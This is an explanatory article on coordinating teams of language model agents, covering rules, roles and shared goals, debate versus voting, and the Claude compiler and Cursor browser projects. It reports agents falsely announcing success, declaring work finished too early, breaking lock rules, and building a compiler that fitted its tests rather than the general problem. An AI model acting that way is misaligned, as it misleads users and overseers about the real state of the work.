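# Coordinating Teams of Language Model Agents: Rules, Roles and Shared Goals

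## Three ways to coordinate language model agents

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to text. A language model agent is such a model working in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools, so it can act as well as answer. The model produces a command, such as a web search or a file edit, receives the result, and continues until the task ends. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle of observing, reasoning and acting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent, for engineering purposes, into the model and a "harness", the ordinary program that assembles each prompt, runs the tools and keeps track of what has happened so far. A multi-agent system puts several agents to work on one task. Coordination determines which agent does what, in what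 order, and when the work is finished.

Suppose three agents have to write a report on a city's bus service, and each can search the web and edit a shared document. Without coordination, all three may start by researching the obvious topic, the history of the network. If one rewrites the paragraph on fares while another corrects a figure in it, whichever saves last overwrites the other's change. The work may also never end, because no agent has the job of declaring the report finished. A reviewer can nearly always find something to improve, and each improvement gives the other two something new to review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that overlapping responsibilities lead to contradictory outputs or infinite loops if they are left implicit.

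Agreement among agents does not always mean that their discussion has settled. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found in its experiments that the agents' reasoning was so volatile that a majority for one answer could shift as discussion continued. Many systems avoid this problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the agents agree.

Computer scientists have coordinated ordinary programs for decades, but their methods need adapting for language model agents. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), much of the older theory assumes that a program behaves the same way every time and that messages have a fixed format. Language model agents behave differently from run to run, and they write their messages in ordinary sentences. The meaning can change from one message to the next with no obvious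 error at any step. For example, "fares rose in most districts" can become "fares rose" two messages later.

### Rules, roles and shared goals

A survey by Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, sorts coordination strategies into rule-based, role-based and model-based. In its notation, O is the collective goal, the outcome that the whole team should produce, and oᵢ is the individual goal of agent i, whatever its instructions or rewards direct it to achieve. In the example, O is a finished report, and o₂ might be a finished section on fares. Agents cooperate when their individual goals together make up the collective one, O = o₁ ∪ o₂ ∪ … ∪ oₙ. The survey's formula for competition requires only that the individual goals differ, which is too loose, because two writers with different sections have different goals but are not rivals. Agents compete when one can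 reach its goal only by hindering another.

Rule-based coordination fixes the form of the interaction in advance, through turn order, voting or locks. Its definition does not include the agents' individual goals oᵢ. A lock on a section, for example, keeps out a second editor regardless of whether that editor would improve or ruin it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe a shared document of this kind, with one operation for writing text and another for locking a section, so that the document handles simultaneous edits instead of the agents. A complete set of rules for the bus report could be short: take the first unwritten section, lock it, write it, release it, and stop when none is left. The three agents could follow these rules without knowing anything about each other.

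In role-based coordination, each agent has a lasting role and is responsible for part of the collective goal (oᵢ ⊂ O). For example, one agent researches, another writes and a third edits. One of the survey's examples is MetaGPT, which organizes agents like a software company with fixed roles. The approach assumes that each agent keeps to its own part and that the parts add up to O, so a task such as checking the figures is missed if no role includes it.

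In shared-goal coordination, every agent holds all of O and chooses its actions based on its beliefs about the situation and its partners. An agent that sees one partner reading fare tables and the other drafting the history can infer that nobody is working on the route map, and start on it without being told to. Tran and colleagues describe agents that predict probable outcomes from their input, the state of the environment and the shared goals. Some of the systems they cite rely on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants.

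The survey calls this approach "model-based", which is easy to misread. "Model" here means the agent's working picture of the situation and its partners, not the language model, which runs the agents under all three approaches. The ambiguity has already affected other work. Van Duijn and colleagues adopt the survey's scheme but give "model-level mechanisms" as their example of a strategy other than role assignment, which could mean several things. "Shared-goal" is a safer term, and it names the assumption that causes most of the dispute.

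All three approaches are older than language models. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed rules for mobile robots as a middle way between having one programmer control every robot and having the robots negotiate at every encounter. For example, a law that robots keep to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without central control or negotiation. For roles, Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, set out Moise+, a scheme for describing organisations of software agents. A role in Moise+ is a set of constraints that an agent accepts on joining a group, including obligations and permissions to take on particular bundles of goals. A worked example in *Organisation Oriented Programming with Moise+* (Hübner, 2009) is close to the bus report. An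 editor writes the title, abstract and section titles, two writers fill in the sections, and then the editor adds the conclusion while one of the writers compiles the references. For shared goals, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, asked what makes drivers in a convoy a team when drivers coordinated only by traffic rules are not. They answered that a team has a joint commitment, an idea that Cohen and Levesque (1991) took further in *Teamwork*. All members hold the goal, and a member who privately discovers that it is achieved or impossible must make that known to the rest. Without this duty, a lead driver who realises that he does not know the way could speed off and leave the other driver behind.

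### A charge against all three

Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Coop*, use nearly the same classification and criticise all three categories. They argue that rules constrain behaviour so strictly that they compromise the agents' autonomy, and that static roles limit adaptability when the environment changes. Shared-goal methods, which they call "model-oriented", in their view assume that goals are aligned and therefore cannot deal with conflicts of interest. In their setting, each agent maximises its own reward, rᵢ, while the group's result is a separate quantity, R, and an action that raises one agent's rᵢ can lower R. They propose a scheme of payments between these self-interested agents, which the criticism of existing methods helps to justify. That criticism takes up one sentence of their introduction, supported by citations. It is therefore a hypothesis about a large and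 varied set of systems, and only evidence from particular systems can confirm it.

The survey by Tran and colleagues lists different weaknesses. It says that rules cope badly with unforeseen situations and multiply as tasks grow more complex. Roles can be rigid, can leave gaps or cause disputes when badly specified, and depend on good communication between agents. Model-based methods are hard to build and take a lot of computation. The two lists agree on little besides the rigidity of roles. They nearly contradict each other on conflicting goals, since the survey says theory-of-mind methods help agents "even when agents face divergent objectives", the situation in which Hua and colleagues expect failure. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, because the survey means divergence within a common O, as when two agents have different subtasks. Predicting what a partner wants is useful there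 because each agent already has a reason to help. When their interests really conflict, an agent could just as well use the same prediction to outmanoeuvre its partner.

A rigid rule can slow a team down. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) tested agents that had to settle which of them should pursue which goal without negotiating. It compared the language models' own resolutions with a fixed rule that decided by lowest index number. The models' trials produced 8,511 conflicts. For all seven models, letting the model decide shortened the team's average finishing time, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. For scale, an optimal assignment took 13.17 steps and a simple greedy method with no language model took 16.11.

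So the rule did make results worse, though only slightly for some models, and picking by number is a very crude rule. How well the replacement worked also depended on the model. Five models agreed in the first round on more than 90% of conflicts, but two Llama models did so on only 70.7% and 60.6%, fell back on a random draw in 9.3% and 16.3% of cases, and still performed worse than the greedy method. These agents were dividing up goals within one team, so the result doesn't show what happens when an agent gains from the team's failure.

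### Autonomy, adaptability and decision rights

The charge depends on two words that people use loosely. In the classic literature, as Bădică and colleagues summarise it, an agent is autonomous if it operates without direct intervention by humans or others and controls its own actions and internal state. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) also includes independence from predefined rules in the meaning of autonomy. Under that definition, rules necessarily reduce autonomy, so there is no need to investigate whether they do.

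A graded measure of autonomy is more useful than a yes-or-no one. Decision rights are the rights to decide how to divide the work, what order to do it in, when to stop, and what happens in a disagreement. Autonomy is the share of those decisions that the agents make themselves while they work. According to *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (2026), early research treated autonomy as all or nothing, and later researchers had agents attempt a decision themselves and fall back on outside input when necessary.

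Some rules restrict agents more than others. Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out two traffic laws for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. The first sends every robot along one fixed route that snakes through all the grid points. This prevents collisions, but the robots can't plan their own routes, and one may have to take on the order of n² steps to reach a neighboring point. The second law requires robots that can detect others one step away. It adds a coarser grid of one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. The robots can then plan routes close to the shortest possible and still never collide. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) turns this comparison into a design criterion, which is to prefer the least restrictive law that still lets agents achieve their goals.

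Adaptability is how well a team keeps working when the task, the partners or the environment differ from what its designer foresaw. A team can be adaptable even if its agents have little autonomy. The rule "take the first unwritten section" gives the three bus-report agents no choice over which section they write, but if one of them crashes, the team carries on at two thirds of its speed, provided that the crashed agent's lock expires. A team with one researcher, one writer and one editor would stop when the work reached the missing agent's role.

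Four questions about decision rights let us compare very different systems. For the bus report, the answers for the pure form of each approach would be roughly as follows.

| Question | Rules | Roles | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who divides the work? | The designer, through the rule for claiming sections | The designer, or a coordinator agent that assigns tasks | Each agent, from what it sees the others doing |
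| Who sets the order? | The designer, through the same rule | The designer's workflow, or the coordinator | Each agent, as it goes along |
| Who decides that the work is finished? | A fixed condition: no section left | The agent with that function, here the editor | All of them, once they know that they agree |
| What happens if goals diverge? | The rule still applies, if agents cannot evade it | It depends on who notices and has the authority to act | Nothing in the method provides for it |

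Händler divides a team's work into decomposition, orchestration and synthesis, phases that roughly match the first three questions. The last question has no matching phase because the scheme starts from one user's goal and breaks it down. Goals can still diverge, however. Tran and colleagues point out that even in a cooperative team, agents can come into conflict when they interpret a shared objective differently.

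Whether a rule holds despite such a divergence depends on how strictly it is enforced. Hübner separates norms that the system makes impossible to break, for instance by discarding any message that does not follow the protocol, from norms that agents can break at the risk of a sanction. A lock applied by the software is unbreakable in this sense. Agents can break a prompt instruction to leave each other's sections alone, and they may face no sanction unless something checks for violations. Early work on social laws assumed that agents would obey. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that when different designers supply the agents, some laws may be irrational for an agent to follow. Moise+ has a similar limit, since Hübner and colleagues accept that agents may have their own local goals but leave them out of the model.

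Agents' autonomy can help or harm the people they work for. Händler notes that a highly autonomous system may handle complex tasks efficiently but risks straying from its intended purpose, while a tightly aligned one may lack the flexibility for novel situations. For example, an agent that notices the fare data are two years old and finds newer figures without asking saves its user some trouble. But if the same agent drops the section on accidents because the report reads better without it, the user gets an incomplete report. Hua and colleagues treat lost autonomy as a drawback of rules, but a transport office that has to sign the report might want rules because they limit what agents can do on their own.

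Working systems seldom use one approach alone. In the role-based teams that van Duijn and colleagues review, roles determine what each agent should contribute, while protocols (fixed procedures for exchanging messages) determine when and in what form the agents communicate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends handling overlapping roles by adding a rule about which role takes precedence, or an agent whose only role is to arbitrate. A team writing a bus report could combine an editor, locks on sections and a line in every prompt stating the purpose of the whole report.

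When a system mixes these methods, it is hard to tell which one helped or hurt its performance. Van Duijn and colleagues add that a team's better score may come from the collaboration, the protocol, the wording of the role prompts, or the extra computation that several agents use. The three labels therefore fit single decisions better than whole systems. For example, one team may divide its work by role, order it by rule, and let the agents decide together when to stop.

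## Debate and majority vote: fixed rules for reaching an answer

Rule-based coordination is simplest to study on a single question with a known answer, since there is no work to divide. In a majority vote, several agents answer separately and a program picks the most common answer. In multi-agent debate, the agents also read each other's answers and revise their own before the program picks one. In both methods, the designer decides in advance which agents speak, how many times, and how the program picks the group's answer.

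### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the version of debate that later studies use as their baseline. Several copies of one model first answer the question independently. A program then pastes the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The agents usually agree by the end, and if they don't, the program can take the majority answer.

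In one example of debate, two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly got 595, while the other muddled its equations and got 225. After reading the correct solution, the second agent fixed the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 only after another exchange.

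Three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT solved 81.8% of arithmetic problems after two rounds of debate, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for a single agent. On grade-school word problems, debate solved 85%, a majority vote 81% and a single agent 77%. Each test had only 100 problems, so debate's four-point lead over voting on the word problems could easily be chance, but its lead on arithmetic is too large for that.

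Du and colleagues also saw debates converge on wrong answers, which the agents then confidently affirmed. They found the agents "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right:

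10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 ≈ 0.84

If five agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 generalizes this result: the majority of a large enough group of independent voters is almost certainly right, provided that each voter is right more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time.

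If the five agents share one error pattern in half of all cases, so that they are all right or all wrong together, the majority vote in those cases is only as accurate as a single agent, at 70%. Overall accuracy falls from 84% to 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.70, or about 77%. This halves the gain over a single agent, from 14 percentage points to about 7.

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can lose more than half of the accuracy it would gain if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A majority vote of independent voters with the same error rates would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel's vote was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate. Kohli calculates the effective number of independent voters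 as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. More accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agree more often when they are wrong.

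Any procedure that picks one of the models' answers also has a hard limit, because it must fail on questions that every model gets wrong. If these questions make up a share β of the total, the procedure can score at most 1 − β (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). All 67 models in that study failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, which limits any vote among them to 94.8%. Debate can in principle exceed a limit calculated from the agents' first answers, because discussion can produce an answer that no agent started with. Du and colleagues report cases in which every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still found the right one.

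### Does the discussion add anything?

When a debate ends in a vote, both the discussion and the vote may improve the answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by comparing full debates with a vote on the agents' first answers. Each team consisted of five copies of a small open model. They tested the teams on seven benchmarks, with two to five rounds of debate and three arrangements for which agents read each other's answers. The table gives average accuracy, using the best of the nine debate set-ups for each model.

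| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on first answers, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate set-up | 73.8% | 69.9% |

Discussion therefore lost part of the gain from voting. For Qwen, the loss comes from one benchmark, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate set-up 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, the two were practically level, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate, though debate used several times as much compute. Du and colleagues had found the opposite on arithmetic, so the result seems to depend heavily on the model.

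Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a proof that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale during debate, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is also a martingale, because he may win or lose any single bet but on average ends up with what he had.

The model behind the proof works like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose an agent's urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 70%. In a debate round, the agent reads five answers (its own included) and adds one ball for each. If all five are right, the probability rises to 12/15, or 80%. If only two are right, it falls to 9/15, or 60%. If the other agents also have a 70% chance of being right, 3.5 of the five answers will be right on average, so the expected probability after the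 round is (7 + 3.5)/15, which is still 70%.

A vote after discussion can still be less accurate than one before it, because all five agents have read the same answers and tend toward the same conclusion. In this example, the vote's accuracy would fall from 83.7% before discussion to about 82.6% after one round.

The proof assumes that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, and that agents only count answers. An agent that could tell a sound argument from a bad one would add more balls for the sound one, and its expected belief in the truth would rise.

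Choi and colleagues tried to bias debate toward correct answers. In one variant, an agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. This raised accuracy well above voting, but it requires knowing the answer beforehand. Two other variants don't have this requirement. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the previous round's majority, and in the other, they switched to the majority answer with 30% probability. For Qwen, these two variants raised average accuracy in two-round debates to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

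### The evidence that debate helps

The strongest evidence comes from *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines questions on which a correct minority loses the vote. Debate beats voting if the number of these questions it corrects, plus the number it solves that no agent had right, is greater than the number of correct majorities it overturns. Suppose the vote gets 75 of 100 questions right, misses ten that at least one agent had right, and misses 15 that no agent had right. If debate corrects four of the ten and one of the 15 but overturns three of the 75, it gets 77 right, two more than the vote.

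They measured a gain of about two points. Their system ended with a vote followed by a judge, so any improvement could have come from the judge. To check this, they applied the same final step to the agents' first answers, which raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5%. Accuracy reached 78.3% after two rounds of debate and 78.5% after three.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents merely count answers. They took correct and incorrect arguments of equal length, removed every mention of the answers, and showed them to an agent. For both models and both benchmarks in this test, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading correct arguments than after reading incorrect ones. This contradicts the assumption behind the martingale proof, at least for these models. Qwen2.5-3B, an older and smaller model, didn't improve through discussion, as the proof would predict. Newer models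 didn't always benefit either. On one mathematics benchmark, all four teams built on OLMo3-7B scored lower after discussion than in their initial vote, even though correct minority answers were available. Zhao and colleagues say their results don't show that debate is generally better than voting.

Other recent comparisons are less favourable to debate when they account for the computing it uses. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that debate among three agents beat a single agent but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers, which used a similar amount of computing. In its experiments with mixed teams, nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate helped a model trained to reason at length on hard exam questions. Its score rose from 86% after the first round to 90% after debate, compared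 with 87% when agents revised their answers alone. A single agent scored 85%, and the debate used 14.6 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Some researchers try to make the agents better at debating instead. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by a confidence score and proves that this produces an upward drift if confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains models to criticise what they read. Both papers accept the martingale result as a description of ordinary debate and try to break its assumptions.

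### Voting or consensus

A group can also keep talking until enough members accept one solution. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, using three agents based on Llama 3 8B. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average on reasoning tasks, while consensus scored 2.8 points higher on knowledge tasks. Voting's lead on reasoning tasks ranged from 0.2 points on a set of multi-step questions to 13.1 on reading comprehension and 26.4 on murder mysteries.

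The rules also changed how long the agents talked. Voting could begin only after the third round, while consensus took 1.42 rounds on average, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the decision method. In a separate test, more rounds before a vote slightly lowered accuracy.

Approval voting lets an agent endorse any number of answers. It failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer. The best rule may also depend on the model. For legal reasoning, *L-MAD* (2026) found that consensus generally worked better with models of 30 billion parameters or more, while voting worked better with 8-billion-parameter models, which tended to accept the first or dominant argument uncritically.

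An older line of experiments tested only whether agents can agree, using tasks with no right answer. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 100 and told the group to converge, without saying how. Most agents moved to the average of everyone's numbers, and most groups converged. Two agents told to be suggestible could swap numbers forever. A stubborn agent pulled a suggestible one to its own number, and several stubborn agents could split a group of ten into two camps. In one run, an agent wrongly believed that all the others were moving to 81 and chose 81 too, and the others gradually followed.

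Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, made the task harder by requiring the final number to be one that an agent had started with, which rules out most averages. The agents had no stake in the outcome and none was hostile, yet only 41.6% of the 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. Most failures were timeouts rather than wrong numbers.

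A shared goal was therefore not enough to produce agreement, even when the agents had nothing to disagree about. Fixed rules can help. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) passed the agents' numbers through filters from classical distributed computing, which discard extreme values before combining the rest. When every agent could communicate with every other, the filters restored agreement where prompting alone had failed.

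### What the rules assume and what they cost

Voting and debate need agents that follow the procedure and make partly independent errors. Software can enforce the vote count and the number of debate rounds, but it cannot make an agent reconsider its answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, the model trained to reason changed its answers 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, while other models of similar size changed theirs 42% to 90% of the time under the same protocol.

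A vote count, like a lock on a section, works the same way whatever the agents' goals are, but the accuracy of the result depends on those goals. If one of the five agents in the yes-or-no example always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only if at least three of the other four agents are, which happens about 65% of the time. The group is then less reliable than one honest agent.

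Fixed procedures also take decisions away from the agents. Suppose five agents debate whether bus fares rose last year, and after the final round one of them notices that the fare table is two years old. In the basic protocol, that agent cannot ask for another round or a different procedure. An agent that doesn't know the answer cannot abstain either, so its guess counts as much as a well-supported answer. Even when an agent presents evidence in time, the others may ignore it. The later section on Claude agent teams covers this failure, along with identical agents making identical choices.

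Adaptive rules ease some of these problems, and the simplest ones decide when to stop. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), a language model scores the agents' agreement after each round, and a statistical test ends the debate once the score is clear enough. This saves computation, but according to the paper, the rule "does not improve an answer by itself". *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a moderator both to end the debate and to choose the answer. On a mathematics benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, the full moderator scored 35.8%. The score was 28.0% when the moderator only chose the answer, and 29.4% or 33.6% when it only decided when to stop, depending on how the system then picked the answer.

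Other rules determine which agents speak. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) let one leader answer alone and bring in other agents only when the probabilities behind its answer show uncertainty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on a mathematics benchmark, this method scored 87.2% using about 1,100 tokens per question. A vote among seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and ordinary debate scored 74.8% with 11,800.

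*12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulates a jury in which a selector chooses the next speaker and makes sure that one designated juror gets turns even when in the minority. The jury votes every twelve turns, and the deliberation ends in a hung jury after three votes in a row without any change. The group can therefore end without a verdict, though each juror still has to vote guilty or not guilty.

These designs reduce waste, and some protect dissent or allow a non-answer, but they mostly leave the extra decisions to a moderator, a selector or a threshold that the designer chose. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, by contrast, the agents could end a run by a two-thirds vote, though many runs reached the 50-round limit instead.

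## Lock files and claimed tasks: a compiler and a web browser

A large computer program consists of thousands of smaller jobs. Agents writing one together can divide the work with a rule like the one for the bus report: each agent claims a task before starting it. Two companies tried this around the start of 2026. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, 16 agents wrote a compiler under such a rule. At Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, 20 agents got in each other's way so badly under a similar rule that the engineer in charge dropped it and assigned roles instead.

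### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language from scratch. The team had no coordinator, and the agents could not send each other messages. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. The agents shared their changes through a common repository using Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code.

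An agent claimed a task by creating a text file. Suppose the compiler cannot yet read "if" statements. The procedure is then:

1. The agent looks in a folder called current_tasks and sees that nobody has claimed this problem.
2. It adds a file named parse_if_statement.txt to the folder and uploads it to the shared repository. This file is the lock.
3. It writes and tests the missing code in its own copy.
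4. It downloads what the other agents have changed in the meantime, merges those changes with its own, uploads the result and deletes the lock file.
5. Its session ends. A loop starts a new session in a fresh container, and the new agent looks for another task.

Two agents may check the folder at the same moment, find the problem free, and both write the lock file. Git accepts the first upload and rejects the second, because the second agent's copy no longer matches the shared version. That agent then has to download the latest version, where it finds the lock file and picks a different task. In terms of Hübner's distinction between enforced and breakable norms, software enforces the ban on double claims, but an agent can still break the rule to claim a task, which exists only in its instructions.

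The locks applied to tasks, so two agents with different tasks could still change the same lines of code. Carlini writes that such conflicts were frequent and that the agents resolved them on their own when merging.

Carlini also let the agents decide how to divide the work and in what order to do it. They mostly took whatever problem seemed most obvious next. An agent stuck on a bug would often keep notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks, which mattered because every new session started with no memory of earlier ones. The agents could not decide when to stop, because the loop restarted them forever, although one agent accidentally ended its own loop by killing the process that ran it. The lock-file rule forbids only taking a task that another agent has already claimed, so it is less open to Hua and colleagues' objection that rules constrain agents too strictly.

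Over two weeks, the team ran nearly 2,000 sessions and produced about 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system) for three families of processors, as well as several databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

### Tests in place of a coordinator

Nobody assigned work, so the agents used the tests to find out what remained to be done. A failing test shows that something is missing, and often roughly where. Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests and the feedback they gave, and warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to prevent this.

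Claude cannot tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini also added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, which let it recognise a test it had just broken. Samples differed between agents, so the team as a whole still covered all the tests.

As long as there were hundreds of failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. This method stopped working at the Linux kernel, because locks can only keep agents apart if there are separate tasks to lock, and compiling the kernel was one giant task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini writes that having 16 agents was no help at this point.

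Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault lay outside the files that Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC too. Each agent now had its own files to examine and bugs to fix. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and the agents needed another method to find these pairs.

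The locking rule stayed the same throughout. The team recovered because a human found a way to split one task into many, so the recovery is weak evidence that the agents could adapt on their own.

Carlini gave some agents lasting roles as well as rules. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler itself faster, one worked on the efficiency of the compiled code, one criticised and restructured the design from the viewpoint of an experienced programmer, and one maintained the documentation. An agent looking for the next failing test would probably never pick most of these jobs, since duplicate code, for example, does not make a test fail.

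Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM and Clang compilers, reviewed the result in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner calls it "a competent textbook implementation" and finds that several design choices served to pass tests instead of solving the general problem. He expects it to cope poorly with programs outside its test suite, and cites the reported bugs as confirmation. Carlini acknowledges that the compiler produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off, and that it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on common PC processors. The tests that kept the team coordinated also seem to have limited what it aimed for.

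### Cursor's browser: from locks to planners

Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, wanted agents to build a web browser from scratch. A single agent had lost track of the work and often announced success when the work was far from finished. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Lin described the first attempt with a team. All agents had equal status and shared one file that showed what everyone was doing. Each agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its status. It had to lock the file first so that two agents couldn't take the same task.

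The agents held the lock for too long or never released it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, and sometimes changed the file without it. An agent could also crash while holding the lock. Even when locking worked, twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's February follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three agents. More detailed prompts did not help, and the agents rarely used a tool that let them wait for a particular colleague's work.

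Lin then removed the locks. Any agent could read the file, but an agent's update failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This is called optimistic concurrency control because it assumes that clashes will be rare and handles them only when they occur. It was simpler and more robust than locking, but the agents now avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the work went on for long periods without progress.

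Better locks would not have fixed this, because a claiming rule stops two agents from taking the same task but doesn't ensure that every task is taken. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a related weakness in which agents struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The later section on Claude agent teams covers the paper's experiments.

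Lin's next step was to separate roles, which took several attempts. The table follows the order in the follow-up post.

| Design | Who divided the work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a locked file | Each agent for itself | Most of the time went on waiting |
| Equal agents without locks | Each agent for itself | Nobody took on hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The executor, following the planner's plan | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not change midway |
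| Executor and workers | The executor | The executor had too many duties |
| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner, for its own part | Lin reports no need for further major changes |

In the four-role design, the planner set out the approach, the executor was responsible for carrying it out and assigned tasks to the workers, and the judge decided whether the job was complete or needed another round. This design solved many of the coordination problems but was too rigid, so Lin let the executor plan as well. Lin also removed the judge because the agents were reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The overloaded executor then paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself, created only a few narrow tasks, and declared the project finished too early.

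In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When part of the project is large enough, it creates a subplanner for that part, which can create subplanners of its own. Workers each take one task, complete it in their own copy of the code, and send the planner a report that includes any concerns and unexpected findings. They don't communicate with each other and have no information about the larger system. Most agents had far less autonomy than under the original rule, which let each choose its own work, but the team got much more done.

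The two posts differ slightly about the judge. In January, Lin described it as part of the system that built the browser, but according to the follow-up, the final design no longer included it. Lin also removed an "integrator", an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to queue for it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, interviewed Lin about the browser, FastRender, in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). According to the interview, the system ran about 2,000 agents at once at its peak. Lin said most changes caused no merge conflict because the planners divided the work into parts that barely overlapped. The planners kept the agents' work separate, as the lock files did for the compiler team.

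Lin also chose to allow some errors. When every change had to be completely correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it and undo each other's work. The compiler agents had the same problem with the Linux kernel. When errors were allowed, other agents usually fixed them soon afterwards. Lin describes the error rate as small and steady, and suggests keeping a separate clean version that an agent regularly repairs before release.

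### What outsiders made of the browser

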